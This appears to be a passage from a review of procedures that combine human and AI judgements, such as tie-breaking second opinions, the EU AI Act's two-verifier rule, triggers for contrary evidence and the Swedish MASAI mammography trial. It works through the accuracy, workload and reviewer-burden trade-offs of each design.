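With the weaker AI, the procedure does better than either a person or the AI alone. With the stronger AI, it does six points worse than the AI alone but 19 points better than one unaided person.

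The procedure overrules the AI only when both people contradict it. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the two people correct 9.8 of the AI's mistakes per 100 cases and overrule 7.2 of its right answers. When the AI is right 95% of the time, they correct 2.4 mistakes and overrule 8.6 right answers. Under the formula, the procedure beats the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 7 to 3, or 49 to 9 when squared, so they improve on any AI that is right less than about 84% of the time. People who are right 90% of the time would improve on an AI with up to 98.8% accuracy.

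An organisation that legally or ethically can't let an AI decide alone may care more about how the procedure compares with using only people. A majority vote of three people who are each right 70% of the time is right in 78.4% of cases. Even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree, the vote takes an average of 2.42 people per case, compared with 1.38 for the hybrid procedure with the weaker AI.

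### What shared errors do

Two judges' errors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. This is rarely true in practice, because a blurred image is hard for everyone and doctors with the same training may overlook the same signs.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues model shared errors by assuming that a judge repeats the first person's answer in some fraction of cases and answers independently in the rest. The repetition is only a mathematical device, since people can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers. The table below applies their model to people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, with these accuracies held fixed throughout.

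| Shared errors | First person and AI agree on a wrong answer | Cases that need a second person | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 38.0% | 82.6% |
| AI repeats the first person's answer on a quarter of cases | 11.3% | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| Second person repeats the first person's answer on half of cases | 6.0% | 38.0% | 76.3% |

If the AI and the first reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, more wrong answers go through without a second review. Fewer cases also go to a second reader, so a manager who tracked only workload would think the procedure was working well.

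If the reviewer and the tie-breaker tend to make the same mistakes, the tie-breaker is a poor check on the reviewer. When the reviewer is wrong and the AI is right, an independent tie-breaker gets the case right 70% of the time. The tie-breaker in the last row does so only 35% of the time, which makes the procedure less accurate than the AI alone.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* also tests the procedure on six existing datasets, which cover skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28–44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In five, people's answers overlapped more with other people's than with the AI's, which makes tie-breakers less useful.

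The procedure also lets a designer choose which kind of error to avoid. Most models produce a probability, and the designer sets the threshold above which the AI's answer is "cancer". With a threshold of zero, the AI calls every case cancer, so two people have to agree that a patient is healthy before she is cleared. At the opposite extreme, the AI calls every case healthy, so two people have to agree that she has cancer before she is diagnosed. Thresholds in between allow compromises that a vote among people can't, because nobody can adjust a doctor's threshold so precisely.

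### Comparison with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the procedure with the usual design, in which people see the AI's answer and then make the final decision. Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies. The others covered online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and criminal rearrest. The researchers simulated the procedure using judgements that people had made without AI. They formed every possible pair of people for each case and worked out what answer each pair would have reached with the AI.

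The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3. For four datasets, the individual interval included zero.

The procedure also needed a second person in 20–49% of cases, while AI advice needs only one person per case. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra human work. A comparison using the same amount of human work would also give the reviewers with AI advice a colleague's help on about a third of their cases.

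Berger and colleagues explain the gain by looking at cases where the first person's answer differed from the AI's. The table shows how often the final answer in these cases was the AI's.

| Who settled the disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| A second person, judging independently | 71% | 53% |

The gap between the two columns is 14 points for advised people and 18 for tie-breakers, so by this simple measure tie-breakers were only a little better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones. The main difference is that they sided with the AI far more often, because they had no earlier answer to defend. This helped because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In every 100 cases, tie-breakers settled about eight more disagreements correctly when the AI was right and about four fewer when it was wrong.

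The tie-breakers' results also show that their errors in these datasets were not independent of the AI's. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong. The two rates would have been equal if the errors were independent, so cases that the AI gets wrong seem to be hard for people too.

Across all cases, including those where the first person agreed with the AI, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, it would be more accurate overall if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A tie-breaker helps when the AI is fairly good, unlike designs that make people doubt the AI, such as two-sided explanations, which help mainly when it is weak.

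Explanations did little to close the gap. In 16 further comparisons, people saw an explanation of the AI's answer, and in most of them the answer too. The procedure did better than these people in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three where it did worse involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%. With those figures, the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of only about 70%, because the person who settles disagreements is right only about half the time.

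The tie-breaker's skill mattered a lot. In the five datasets where the same people had judged with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted these people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When the tie-breaker came from the best group, the procedure beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. It did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the weakest group. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and keep its most accurate senior doctors for the disagreements.

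These results may not carry over fully to a working hospital. The people in the datasets didn't know their answers would be used to break ties, whereas a real tie-breaker knows that every case is in dispute and may approach it differently. First reviewers might also take less care once they know that an AI is checking them. If they began to consult another AI before answering, their judgement would no longer be independent.

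### Why the second person should not see the first answer

A second person who is sent everything known about the case, including what the first person and the AI concluded, may drift towards the first answer. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial in *JAMA Dermatology*, measured how strongly this happens among dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue under a microscope.

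Each of the 149 pathologists interpreted one of five sets of 18 skin biopsies, which ranged from harmless to invasive melanoma. According to Advisory Board, they first worked without information from a colleague. More than a year later, they interpreted the same biopsies again without knowing they had seen them before. This time, a random selection of the cases came with another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than the participant's first diagnosis.

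The random selection matters because people who read a slide twice sometimes change their minds anyway. The researchers could separate the influence of an earlier diagnosis from this ordinary inconsistency by comparing cases with and without one. Healio (2022) reports that after seeing a more severe diagnosis, the pathologists were 1.52 times as likely to give a more severe one as when they saw none. After seeing a less severe diagnosis, they were 1.38 times as likely to give a less severe one. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

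The pathologists didn't recognise how much this affected them. In a survey before the trial, 85% said they preferred to see the earlier diagnosis before giving a second opinion, and none thought it influenced them greatly. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 31% said they ignored first reports. These pathologists shifted almost as much as the others when they saw a less severe diagnosis. They seemed to resist more severe diagnoses somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. Telling tie-breakers to ignore the first answer is therefore unlikely to be enough.

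Elmore and colleagues recommend that doctors giving a second opinion not see the first one if the aim is an independent diagnosis. The same reasoning applies to the AI's answer, although the trial tested only diagnoses from other pathologists. It also didn't test what happens when a doctor sees two conflicting answers, as a tie-breaker might. The influences of the two answers could partly cancel out, or the tie-breaker could favour whichever source has more prestige.

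Even when a hospital hides the earlier answers, the second doctor still knows that the first doctor and the AI disagreed. The hospital could avoid this by mixing in some cases on which the two had agreed. This would take more of the second doctor's time, but it would also show how often the first doctor and the AI agree on something a colleague would question.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022) used ethical arguments to reach almost the same procedure in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They ask whether an AI can replace the colleague who gives a second opinion, and they focus on who can be held responsible for the decision.

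They start with how doctors handle disagreement. A second opinion comes from an equal, so the physician in charge may not dismiss it without justification. The two can compare reasons, and one may persuade the other, or both may decide they need another test. Whatever they settle on, the physician in charge can explain the decision to the patient.

An AI can't take part in that exchange. Kempt and Nagel accept that software such as LIME, which the hotel-review experiment used to highlight words, reveals something about how a model reached its answer. But they argue that the physician has to interpret its output, and so supplies the reasons a colleague would have given. The model also doesn't change its diagnosis in response to a good argument. A physician who disagrees with it must therefore either follow a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say where it went wrong.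 Kempt and Nagel don't think a record of high accuracy solves this, because it doesn't explain a particular patient's diagnosis.

They compare the situation to one where a colleague with an excellent record gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before the two doctors can discuss it. The physician in charge should not simply adopt that diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer defend it or take responsibility for it.

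Yet refusing to use an accurate AI would also harm patients. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose the "rule of disagreement", under which the AI may give the second opinion. If the AI confirms the physician's diagnosis, nothing further is required, but if it contradicts the diagnosis, the physician must ask another physician.

They admit the rule gives up some of the benefits of AI. A doctor still has to diagnose every patient first, so the rule saves less time than having an AI make the first diagnosis. It also assumes a second doctor is available. Where there are no doctors at all, they think the need for care outweighs the concern about responsibility. Doctors may also break the rule by looking at the AI's answer before forming their own, which would turn the second opinion into ordinary AI advice.

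The rule and the statistical procedure call for a second doctor in the same cases but give that doctor different roles. Kempt and Nagel expect the doctors to resolve disagreements by exchanging reasons, whereas the procedure's formula assumes that the second doctor judges alone. A hospital could do both by having the second doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the first doctor's, and then having the two discuss the case. The recorded diagnosis would be independent, and the discussion could still correct a mistake that one of them can explain.

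### Objections to the rule

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that no single rule suits every disagreement, and they reject general policies of deferring to the AI or overruling it. Their invented example is a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment.

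A second opinion could do harm here by delaying treatment, which works for such clots only if it comes promptly. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving the hospital with three opinions instead of two. Both points are sound, but they limit the rule more than they refute it. Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnoses, and Pozzi and colleagues extend it to the choice of treatment. Neither problem is serious when the question is whether a mole is cancerous and the patient can wait a day. The accuracy formula has the same limits because it also assumes two possible answers and a second person with time to judge.

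Pozzi and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to how the rule treats agreement. They call it unwarranted to demand an explanation only when the doctor and the AI differ, since nobody knows in advance which of them is right. Jongsma and Sand had pointed out in 2022 that the two may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues also cite Rosenbacke's work on false confirmation.

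Judging by the formula, this objection is partly right. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time. The final answer is right only 70% of the time when they disagree, which is a good reason to use the second doctor's time on those cases. But the agreed answers still include six mistakes in every 100 cases, or eleven if the AI shares errors with the first doctor as in the table above, and none of these would be sent to the second doctor. A second reading of a random sample of agreed cases would at least show how common these mistakes are.

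Pozzi and colleagues also think a disagreement can be more valuable than its resolution. Dr Parker and the AI may differ because they have different evidence. The AI may have only the scan, while she has seen that the patient is stable and heard that he worries about blood thinners after a bad experience. They may also weigh the risk of bleeding differently, or disagree about what matters most to the patient. Once she knows the source of the conflict, Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. A procedure that only allows a choice between the two original answers would miss that option.

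If the second doctor has only the scan to break the tie, she will be missing the same information the AI was missing, and may side with it for that reason. She needs to examine the patient or read notes of what he said, with the first doctor's conclusion removed. The datasets behind the statistical results hardly test this problem, because people and AI mostly judged the same image, video or text.

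### Two human verifiers in EU law

European law requires a second person in one area outside medicine. Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that provisions of this kind don't explain when overruling is appropriate.

Paragraph 5 applies more narrowly, to remote biometric identification, for example when software compares a face in camera footage with a database and proposes a name. The organisation using the system may not act on the match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the uses with the most serious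 consequences may be exempt.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification.

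Unlike a tie-breaker, the EU rule requires two people to verify every match that the organisation wants to act on, even if nobody has objected, and either of them can block action by refusing to confirm the match. This protects people from false matches but loses some true ones. Suppose each verifier confirms 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones.

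Both verifiers also start from the name the software proposed, so neither judges independently of the AI. "Separately" seems to mean that they should judge independently of each other, and the protection depends heavily on that. If the second verifier repeated the first one's answer half the time, the pair would confirm 19.5% of false matches, more than twice as many as two independent verifiers would.

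## When to show contrary evidence and what it costs reviewers

Contrary evidence makes reviewers reject some wrong recommendations, but also some right ones. Whether accuracy rises depends on how many recommendations of each kind there are and how strongly the evidence affects reviewers' decisions about them. Contrary evidence also takes up reviewers' time, and sometimes the time of other experts. A system can limit both problems by using a rule, called the trigger, to show contrary evidence only on cases where the AI is more likely than usual to be wrong.

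### The break-even condition

Take cases with two possible answers and an AI that is right with probability a. Suppose contrary evidence lowers the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers follow by D_w, and the share of right ones by D_c. Each wrong recommendation they stop following becomes a correct decision, and each right one they stop following becomes a mistake. Wrong recommendations make up 1 − a of the cases, so:

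change in accuracy = (1 − a)·D_w − a·D_c

The change is positive only if D_w/D_c is greater than the AI's odds of being right, a/(1 − a). This condition comes from counting cases, not from a published study.

| AI accuracy | D_w/D_c must exceed | Largest D_c that a D_w of 20 points can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 13.3 points |
| 75% | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1 points |

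The more accurate the AI, the harder it is to justify showing dissent on every case. In 1,000 cases, an AI with 75% accuracy makes 250 errors that reviewers could correct and gives 750 right answers that they could wrongly overturn. At 95% accuracy, there are 50 errors and 950 right answers, so the evidence has to be far more selective about which answers it leads reviewers to change if it is to correct as many as it spoils. It may well become less selective, because the mistakes a good system still makes are probably hard for people to spot too. In the datasets Berger and colleagues used for their tie-breaking procedure, people were less accurate on disputed cases when the AI was wrong.

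The ratios in earlier experiments were well below what would be needed with an accurate AI. The ratio was about 2 for the high-agreement peers in the first film-review experiment, 1.5 for ChatGPT's two-sided explanations, and about 3.5 for the house-price display, where people could also reject a wrong price and choose another wrong one. All three experiments used fairly weak AIs, and people might react differently to a counter-argument if they knew the AI was right nine times in ten, but nothing in those results suggests a ratio near 9.

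The condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is k times smaller. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time both when it says "healthy" and when it says "cancer", and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test. Contrary evidence is then worth showing against "healthy" if the ratio exceeds 1.9, but against "cancer" only if it exceeds 190. A hospital might reasonably decide to show it only when the AI says "healthy".

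Small values of D_c matter a lot, but experiments rarely have enough data to measure them. If reviewers normally follow 95% of right recommendations, a study needs about 2,200 right recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 93%. It needs more if each reviewer judges many cases, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A small experiment that finds "no significant rise in underreliance" may therefore have missed a rise large enough to cancel the benefit.

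### How a trigger changes the result

In this invented example, an AI assesses 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Contrary evidence takes the reviewer 15 extra seconds each time it is shown, about what the evidence displays added to each estimate in Kornowicz's income experiment. It makes reviewers 20 percentage points less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong and 2 points less likely when it is right. The designer can show the evidence on every case or only on the 150 cases that a trigger flags, 60 of which the AI got wrong.

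| | Every case | Flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with contrary evidence | 1,000 | 150 |
| AI errors among them | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that reviewers newly catch | 20 | 12 |
| Right answers that reviewers newly reject | 18 | 1.8 |
| Net errors avoided | 2 | 10.2 |
| Extra reviewer time | 250 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

Showing the evidence everywhere costs 125 minutes for each net error avoided. With the trigger, the cost is less than four minutes.

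The trigger works because the AI is right on only 60% of the flagged cases. Contrary evidence improves accuracy there if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, and it is 10 times as likely. On the other 850 cases, the AI is right about 95% of the time. Contrary evidence would correct 8 errors there but spoil about 16 right answers, so leaving it out improves accuracy and saves time. Showing it on 150 random cases instead would save the same amount of time but avoid only 0.3 errors on net.

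The example probably overstates the trigger's benefit, because it assumes that reviewers react the same way on flagged cases as on others. Flagged cases will tend to be hard, and reviewers may be easier to talk out of a right answer on hard cases. Still, D_c could rise a fair amount before the trigger stopped helping. If D_w stayed at 20 points, that would happen when D_c on the flagged cases reached about 13 points.

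The other weakness is that the trigger doesn't flag 40 of the errors. Reviewers who know that the system flags doubtful cases may take an unflagged case as a sign that the AI is right. On average that would be sensible, since the AI is right on 95% of unflagged cases, but it could make reviewers look less carefully at the 40 errors.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If the AI is wrong on it with probability q, showing contrary evidence helps when q·D_w is greater than (1 − q)·D_c, or:

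q > D_c/(D_w + D_c)

The cut-off is 2/22, or about 9%, with the effects in the example, but it would be 33% with the film-review effects of about 12 and 6 points. A designer therefore needs to know how the evidence affects reviewers before choosing how many cases to flag.

### Signals that a trigger can use

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own uncertainty. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, recommendations made with 80% confidence are wrong one time in five, and a designer using the 9% cut-off would show contrary evidence whenever confidence fell below 91%. This method can't find mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and reviewers are least likely to question those without help.

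Disagreement between models can reveal some of the main model's mistakes. In the hotel-review tests by Reingold and colleagues, using disagreement with the best second model as a trigger would have flagged fewer than a tenth of the reviews, and more than half of the flagged recommendations would have been wrong. This trigger would have missed 23 of the main model's 38 mistakes, because both models made them.

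Reviewers can also signal when a second opinion is needed. A reviewer can judge the case before seeing the AI's prediction, and the case goes to a colleague if the two disagree. Or the reviewer can ask for a second opinion when in doubt, as with the "Request" button in the film-review study. Neither method works when the reviewer confidently makes the same mistake as the AI.

### Predicting where doctors will disagree

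A model can also learn to recognise cases on which experts disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to grade damage from diabetes on a five-point scale. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. Most images had grades from one to three doctors, and on more than 20% of the images the doctors disagreed about whether the patient had reached grade 3.

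To turn disagreement into a number, the researchers calculated the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ. If p_l is the share of doctors who gave grade l, then:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p_l²

If two doctors choose grade 2 and one chooses grade 3, the score is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44. If all three agree, it is zero.

A designer can predict this score for a new image in two ways. One is to train an ordinary classifier to predict how doctors' grades will be spread, then put its output into the formula. The other is to train a model to predict the disagreement directly, using images that at least two doctors have graded. Raghu and colleagues recommend the direct method because doctors often know things about the patient that don't appear in the image.

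Suppose, for example, that a certain kind of image comes from two groups of patients of equal size. Based on medical history, every doctor says "refer" for patients in one group and "don't refer" for patients in the other. A classifier that sees only the image learns that half the doctors say "refer", so the formula gives a disagreement of 0.5. But the doctors all agree about each patient, so the correct score is zero, and a model trained on the disagreements themselves learns that score. Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier method overestimates disagreement on average whenever doctors have relevant information that the model lacks.

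In the test on eye images, the direct method was slightly better. Its AUC was 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary classifier and 76.6% for an improved one. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high-disagreement image than to a randomly chosen low-disagreement one, so guessing would give 50%.

Doctors can disagree without the majority being wrong, so Raghu and colleagues also used a smaller set of images that many specialists had graded. For each image, three doctors had also discussed it and agreed on a grade. The best direct model had an AUC of 81.0% for predicting whether the majority of individual grades would differ from the agreed grade, compared with 79.0% for the best classifier. The researchers then ranked the images by how far individual grades differed from the agreed one. The direct models' ranking was about as good as one based on five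 doctors' grades, and the classifiers' ranking was about as good as one based on four.

A hospital could use such a model to decide which patients should see a second doctor, but it isn't necessarily a good way to find AI errors. In the example with two groups of patients, an AI that saw only the image would be wrong half the time, while the direct model would predict no disagreement and flag nothing. A reviewer who knew the patient's history would catch those errors anyway, but one who had only the image would get more help from the classifier's uncertainty.

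Some disagreement also comes from inconsistency. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. A second opinion on such a case may differ from the first for no useful reason. Nobody in Raghu and colleagues' own study made decisions with the model's help, so it doesn't show how much the trigger would improve decisions.

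### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested on a much larger scale whether an AI could trigger a second reading only for the mammograms that needed one. European programmes normally have every mammogram read twice. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the trial found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

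Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, in nearly equal numbers, to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious findings after reading the images without them.

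| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but the result met the trial's preset requirement that the rate be no more than 20% higher. The improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was statistically significant.

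In the AI group, only the 7.2% of examinations with a score of 10 got a second reading, and the system still did at least as well as double reading. But the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing these cases well, because the AI also gave the radiologists scores and marks, and the comparison group had no AI. To measure the effect of choosing cases, researchers would need a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same AI help.

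The trigger also selected examinations where cancer was likely, not those where the AI was likely to be wrong. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the images, and that radiologist knew the score was low. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to have some influence on radiologists. They hoped for fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones.

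The radiologists were told to recall every woman the AI placed in the highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had rejected fewer of the AI's findings, there would probably have been more false alarms.

*ScreenTrustCAD*, another prospective study, used an AI score to add scrutiny rather than remove it. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This is closer to the other designs for contrary evidence because the AI challenges a human decision to take no action. It can catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

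### Time and felt effort

The 44% saving in MASAI was in the number of readings, so the saving in time would be smaller if AI marks made each reading longer. The difference seems unlikely to be large. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites an experiment in which readings averaged 146 seconds without AI and 149 seconds with it. But marks that support or supplement a reading may take less time to consider than an argument against it.

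Measuring time also leaves out how tiring or annoying people find a design. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, examined this for cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified it in 75% of the meals. Some displays gave the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Of three others, one hid the suggestion until people asked for it, one made people answer first, and one delayed it by 30 seconds. None of the displays argued against the AI, so the results show the effects of making people think, not of showing them contrary evidence.

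| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Complexity, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The published averages imply that accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 points when it was right. The gain was nearly 4 times the loss, only just above the 3 times needed to break even with an AI that is right 75% of the time. If the effects were the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by between two and three points.

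Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing displays as significantly more complex but no more mentally demanding, and the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The correlations fit the conclusion better, since people who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that picks the design its staff say they like best could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

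The burden and benefits of forcing may also fall on different people. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler task of spotting the high-carbohydrate ingredient, so it isn't clear that forcing mainly helps people who like to think hard.

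Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured perceived effort in more detail. They asked 214 people to check plans and drafts that an AI had written for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". After each task, people rated their mental effort, time pressure and frustration, among other things, on a version of NASA-TLX, the questionnaire that Kornowicz also used. The four groups' average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.39).

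Ghosh and colleagues say that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing the load. However, only the what-if group had significantly higher overreliance than the assumptions group. The control group did not, so the experiment doesn't establish that the exercise was better than a "Proceed" button.

A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures in two ways. The assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate verdict than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), although it had the highest raw accuracy. People were also more accurate on the tasks with planted errors in this analysis, but less accurate on them in the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted inaccurate verdicts instead of accurate ones. In that case the exercise helped, but the published text doesn't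 make clear which outcome the model predicted.

People's opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy. They rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one alone, although doing both did not significantly improve accuracy. They also rated doing both as significantly more demanding than doing only the assumptions exercise.

Time and felt effort don't necessarily rise together. In the income experiment, participants who received evidence took about a third longer but didn't report a significantly higher load. People can also work at the same speed but find the work more tiring, so measuring only time or only reported effort can miss a burden on reviewers. Most of these participants worked for an hour or less, so their answers are weak evidence of how a reviewer feels at the end of a shift.

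### The burden on other experts

If contrary evidence comes from a person, it takes that person's time as well as the reviewer's 15 seconds. If a colleague needs two minutes to judge a case, asking about all 1,000 cases in the example would take more than 33 hours of colleagues' time, and using the trigger would reduce this to five. With an expert panel, the distribution of requests matters as well as the total, so it was useful that the influence method spread them fairly evenly over the six physicians.

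MASAI provides one of the few measurements of this burden in routine work. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. The AI group had 2,023 meetings and the other group had 1,958, so the AI did not save work by shifting difficult cases to meetings. The published totals match almost exactly if each meeting counts as two readings. A meeting probably takes longer than two ordinary readings, so a count of readings would understate the work of meetings.

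The extra work for reviewers can decide whether a hospital can use a design at all. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes and predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. A trigger that brings in a second radiologist only for selected cases can help with that shortage, but a rule that adds expert readings to an existing process makes it worse, even if it improves accuracy.

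Counting requests still leaves out the time lost to interruptions. A doctor who stops her own work to settle someone else's case needs time to resume it, and the main studies of second opinions and tie-breakers did not measure that time. In the film-review experiments, for instance, the peers had answered everything in advance.

### Habituation over months

Reviewers may also stop paying attention to contrary evidence after seeing a lot of it. The best evidence on this comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about harmful drug combinations and allergies. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites another study in which acceptance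 of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

False alarms seem to be a large part of the problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. One hospital's software averaged 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. After the hospital redesigned the software to issue 75% fewer alerts, doctors accepted it more readily.

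Contrary evidence could easily produce as many false alarms. If a system shows evidence against every recommendation of an AI that is right 90% of the time, that evidence supports the wrong answer in nine out of ten cases, which is close to the hospital's 92%. With the trigger in the example, reviewers would see contrary evidence on one case in seven instead of every case, and it would support the wrong answer 60% of the time.

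Physicians who override an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked a reason just to close the window, but others probably did change the patient's care. A high override rate may also be correct if most alerts are insignificant. The rate doesn't show whether people rejected the right warnings, and a simple rate of agreement with an AI has the same weakness.

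Acceptance of alerts doesn't always decline over the years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers accepted 60–66% of the alerts each year, with no clear trend, while the yearly number of alerts rose from 232 to 612. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients with a record of taking such painkillers and 96% for other patients. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient instead of dismissing the alert automatically. Each prescriber may also have seen the alert rarely, which would help to explain why acceptance didn't decline.

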